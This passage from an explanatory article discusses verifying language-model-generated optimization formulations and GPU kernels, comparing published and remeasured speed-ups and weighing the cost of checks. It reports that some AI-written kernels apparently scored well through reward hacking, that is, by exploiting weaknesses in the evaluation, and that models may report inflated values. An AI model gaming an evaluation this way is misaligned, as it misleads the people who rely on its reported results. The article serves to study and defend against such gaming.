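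Zhu and Xu found no strict case in which comparing optimal values led to a false acceptance, whereas in OptArgus up to 31.1% of the formulations with matching values were faulty. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the certificates left many cases undecided. Even where the system could match the variables of the two formulations, it determined whether they allowed the same solutions in only 246 of 571 cases (43%). Some of the remaining formulations could be faulty despite having the right optimal value.

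The certificates also can't show that the trusted formulation matches the original description. If the trusted formulation contains a mistake, a new formulation with the same mistake will pass.

### When the objective has to be measured

A program can calculate the cost of a delivery plan from a price list, but to find out how fast a piece of software runs, it has to run the software and time it. The result depends on the machine, the test data and the timing method.

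For example, researchers use language models to write faster GPU kernels, which are small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics processor. The usual objective is the speed-up, the running time of a reference program divided by that of the new kernel. A speed-up of 1.2 means the reference takes 20% longer, and a value below 1 means the new kernel is slower.

In *KernelAudit*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) compared published speed-ups with their own measurements for 132 kernels from two projects, CUDA-L1 and Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer. The published values came from the projects' evaluations, not from a model's estimate of its own work.

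| Project | Kernels | Median published speed-up | Median measured speed-up | Median measured-to-published ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA-L1 | 64 | 1.413 | 1.130 | 0.920 |
| AI CUDA Engineer | 68 | 1.143 | 1.051 | 0.958 |
| Both | 132 | 1.283 | 1.094 | 0.935 |

For the typical kernel, the measured speed-up was 6.5% below the published one. (Dividing the two overall medians gives a larger drop of about 15%, but those medians can belong to different kernels.)

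This difference does not show that the projects overstated their results, because Li, Song and colleagues used their own hardware and software, and the reference programs and inputs did not always match the originals. They state that the comparison can't separate these effects.

They also had trouble timing the kernels reliably. As a test, they timed two copies of the same reference program, which should take equally long. The results were too unstable in 394 of 577 cases (68%), so they did not report a speed-up for those kernels. The 132 comparisons therefore come from kernels that were relatively easy to time and may not be typical of the rest.

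Only 22 of the 132 kernels received a certificate. A certificate means that the audit found no violation of its rules, so the share of certified kernels is not the share of true speed-ups. Of the other 110 kernels, 24 gave wrong results, 69 relied on existing library code in ways the audit did not allow, and 17 remained undecided. The library rule was the audit's own, and the original projects had not banned such code altogether. None of the 110 failed because of a timing violation, although the audit had missed one of three timing faults planted to test it. The 22 certified kernels were faster than published, with a median measured speed-up of 1.505 compared with the published 1.146.

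In *EvoEngineer*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a larger drop when they retested the AI CUDA Engineer's released kernels on an Nvidia H100. The median speed-up fell from a reported 1.13 to 0.82, and the number of tasks with a faster kernel fell from 63 to 22. They say reward hacking had affected the original results, meaning some kernels scored well because of weaknesses in the evaluation. They also warn that the reported and retested figures aren't directly comparable, because the original evaluation code was not public.

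Researchers would need to run the old and new tests on the same machine to separate faulty measurement from a change of hardware. Suppose a kernel has a speed-up of 1.4 with the old test on the old machine, 1.2 with the old test on the new machine, and 0.9 with the new test on the new machine. The change of machine multiplied the result by 1.2/1.4 (0.86), and the change of test multiplied it by 0.9/1.2 (0.75). Without a result for the old test on the new machine, which neither study has, researchers would see only the combined drop to 0.64 of the original value.

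The simplest protection for a loop that selects kernels is to time all candidates on the same machine with the same test. The results may not carry over to another machine, but the ranking will at least be fair. Random variation in the timings also brings back the optimizer's curse, so the loop should time the winner again before reporting its speed-up.

### A correct number for too narrow a goal

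An accurate measurement can still reward the wrong change. In Park and Choi's sign-up experiment, removing the email-verification step gained seven sign-ups, so a loop that relied on this count would keep the change even though it let in unverified accounts.

Whether this was an improvement depends on what the website's owner wants. An owner who needs to reach users by email gains little from seven additional sign-ups if ten of the new addresses don't work. Park and Choi acknowledge this weakness in their measure.

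The owner could count only users who confirm their address, or require every version of the site to include the confirmation step. Either rule would stop the program from rewarding the change. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and recomputing the number of sign-ups more carefully would not reveal that a rule was missing.

A language model can help here because it may recognize a problem nobody wrote down, as the stronger judge did when it rejected this change. But its objections are not reliable enough to overrule the measurement, since the same judge also rejected real improvements. It would be sensible to rank by the measured value and have a person review the goal when the model objects.

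### When is checking worth its cost?

For a plan with known data, running the check costs almost nothing, and most of the expense is in writing the program. Let W be the cost of writing it, N the number of answers it will check, p the share of answers with a wrong value, and h the average harm that a wrong value causes. If the check catches all wrong values, it pays for itself when:

p × h > W / N

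Suppose a program that recomputes the values costs $500 to write and checks 1,000 answers, or $0.50 per answer. If 1% of the values are wrong, the program is worth writing if each wrong value would cost more than $50. For a single answer, a wrong value would have to cost more than $50,000, so recalculating it in a spreadsheet would make more sense.

Checking a whole formulation can also take little compute. Li and Hai's tests needed about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds per formulation, far less time than a language model needs to write one. Reviewing the flagged formulations takes people longer. In the main experiment, the tests flagged 1,094 formulations, of which 778 had the wrong optimal value. Reviewers would therefore check about 1.4 formulations for each wrong one they found, so the tests are worthwhile if using a wrong formulation costs more than 1.4 times as much as a review.

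Measured objectives take more work to check, and a strict check may leave many tasks without a usable solution. When Li, Song and colleagues used their audit to choose kernels for 232 tasks, it approved one for only 62 of them (27%). Six simpler checkers approved one for 40% to 90% of the tasks. But human reviewers found violations in 15% to 41% of the kernels that the simpler checkers chose, compared with one or two of the audit's 62 (one kernel had not been reviewed). The audit is the better choice if a faulty kernel would do serious damage, but a team that can easily replace a bad kernel might prefer a simpler checker.

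A loop can run fewer checks by recomputing a candidate's value only when the reported value beats the best verified value so far. If 50 candidates arrive in random order and all reports are accurate, an average of about 4.5 will set a new record and need a check. The loop will need more checks if the search steadily improves or if many reports are inflated. An inflated value can't block later solutions, because the loop immediately replaces it with the verified value. However, the loop may never check a good solution if the model reports too low a value for it.
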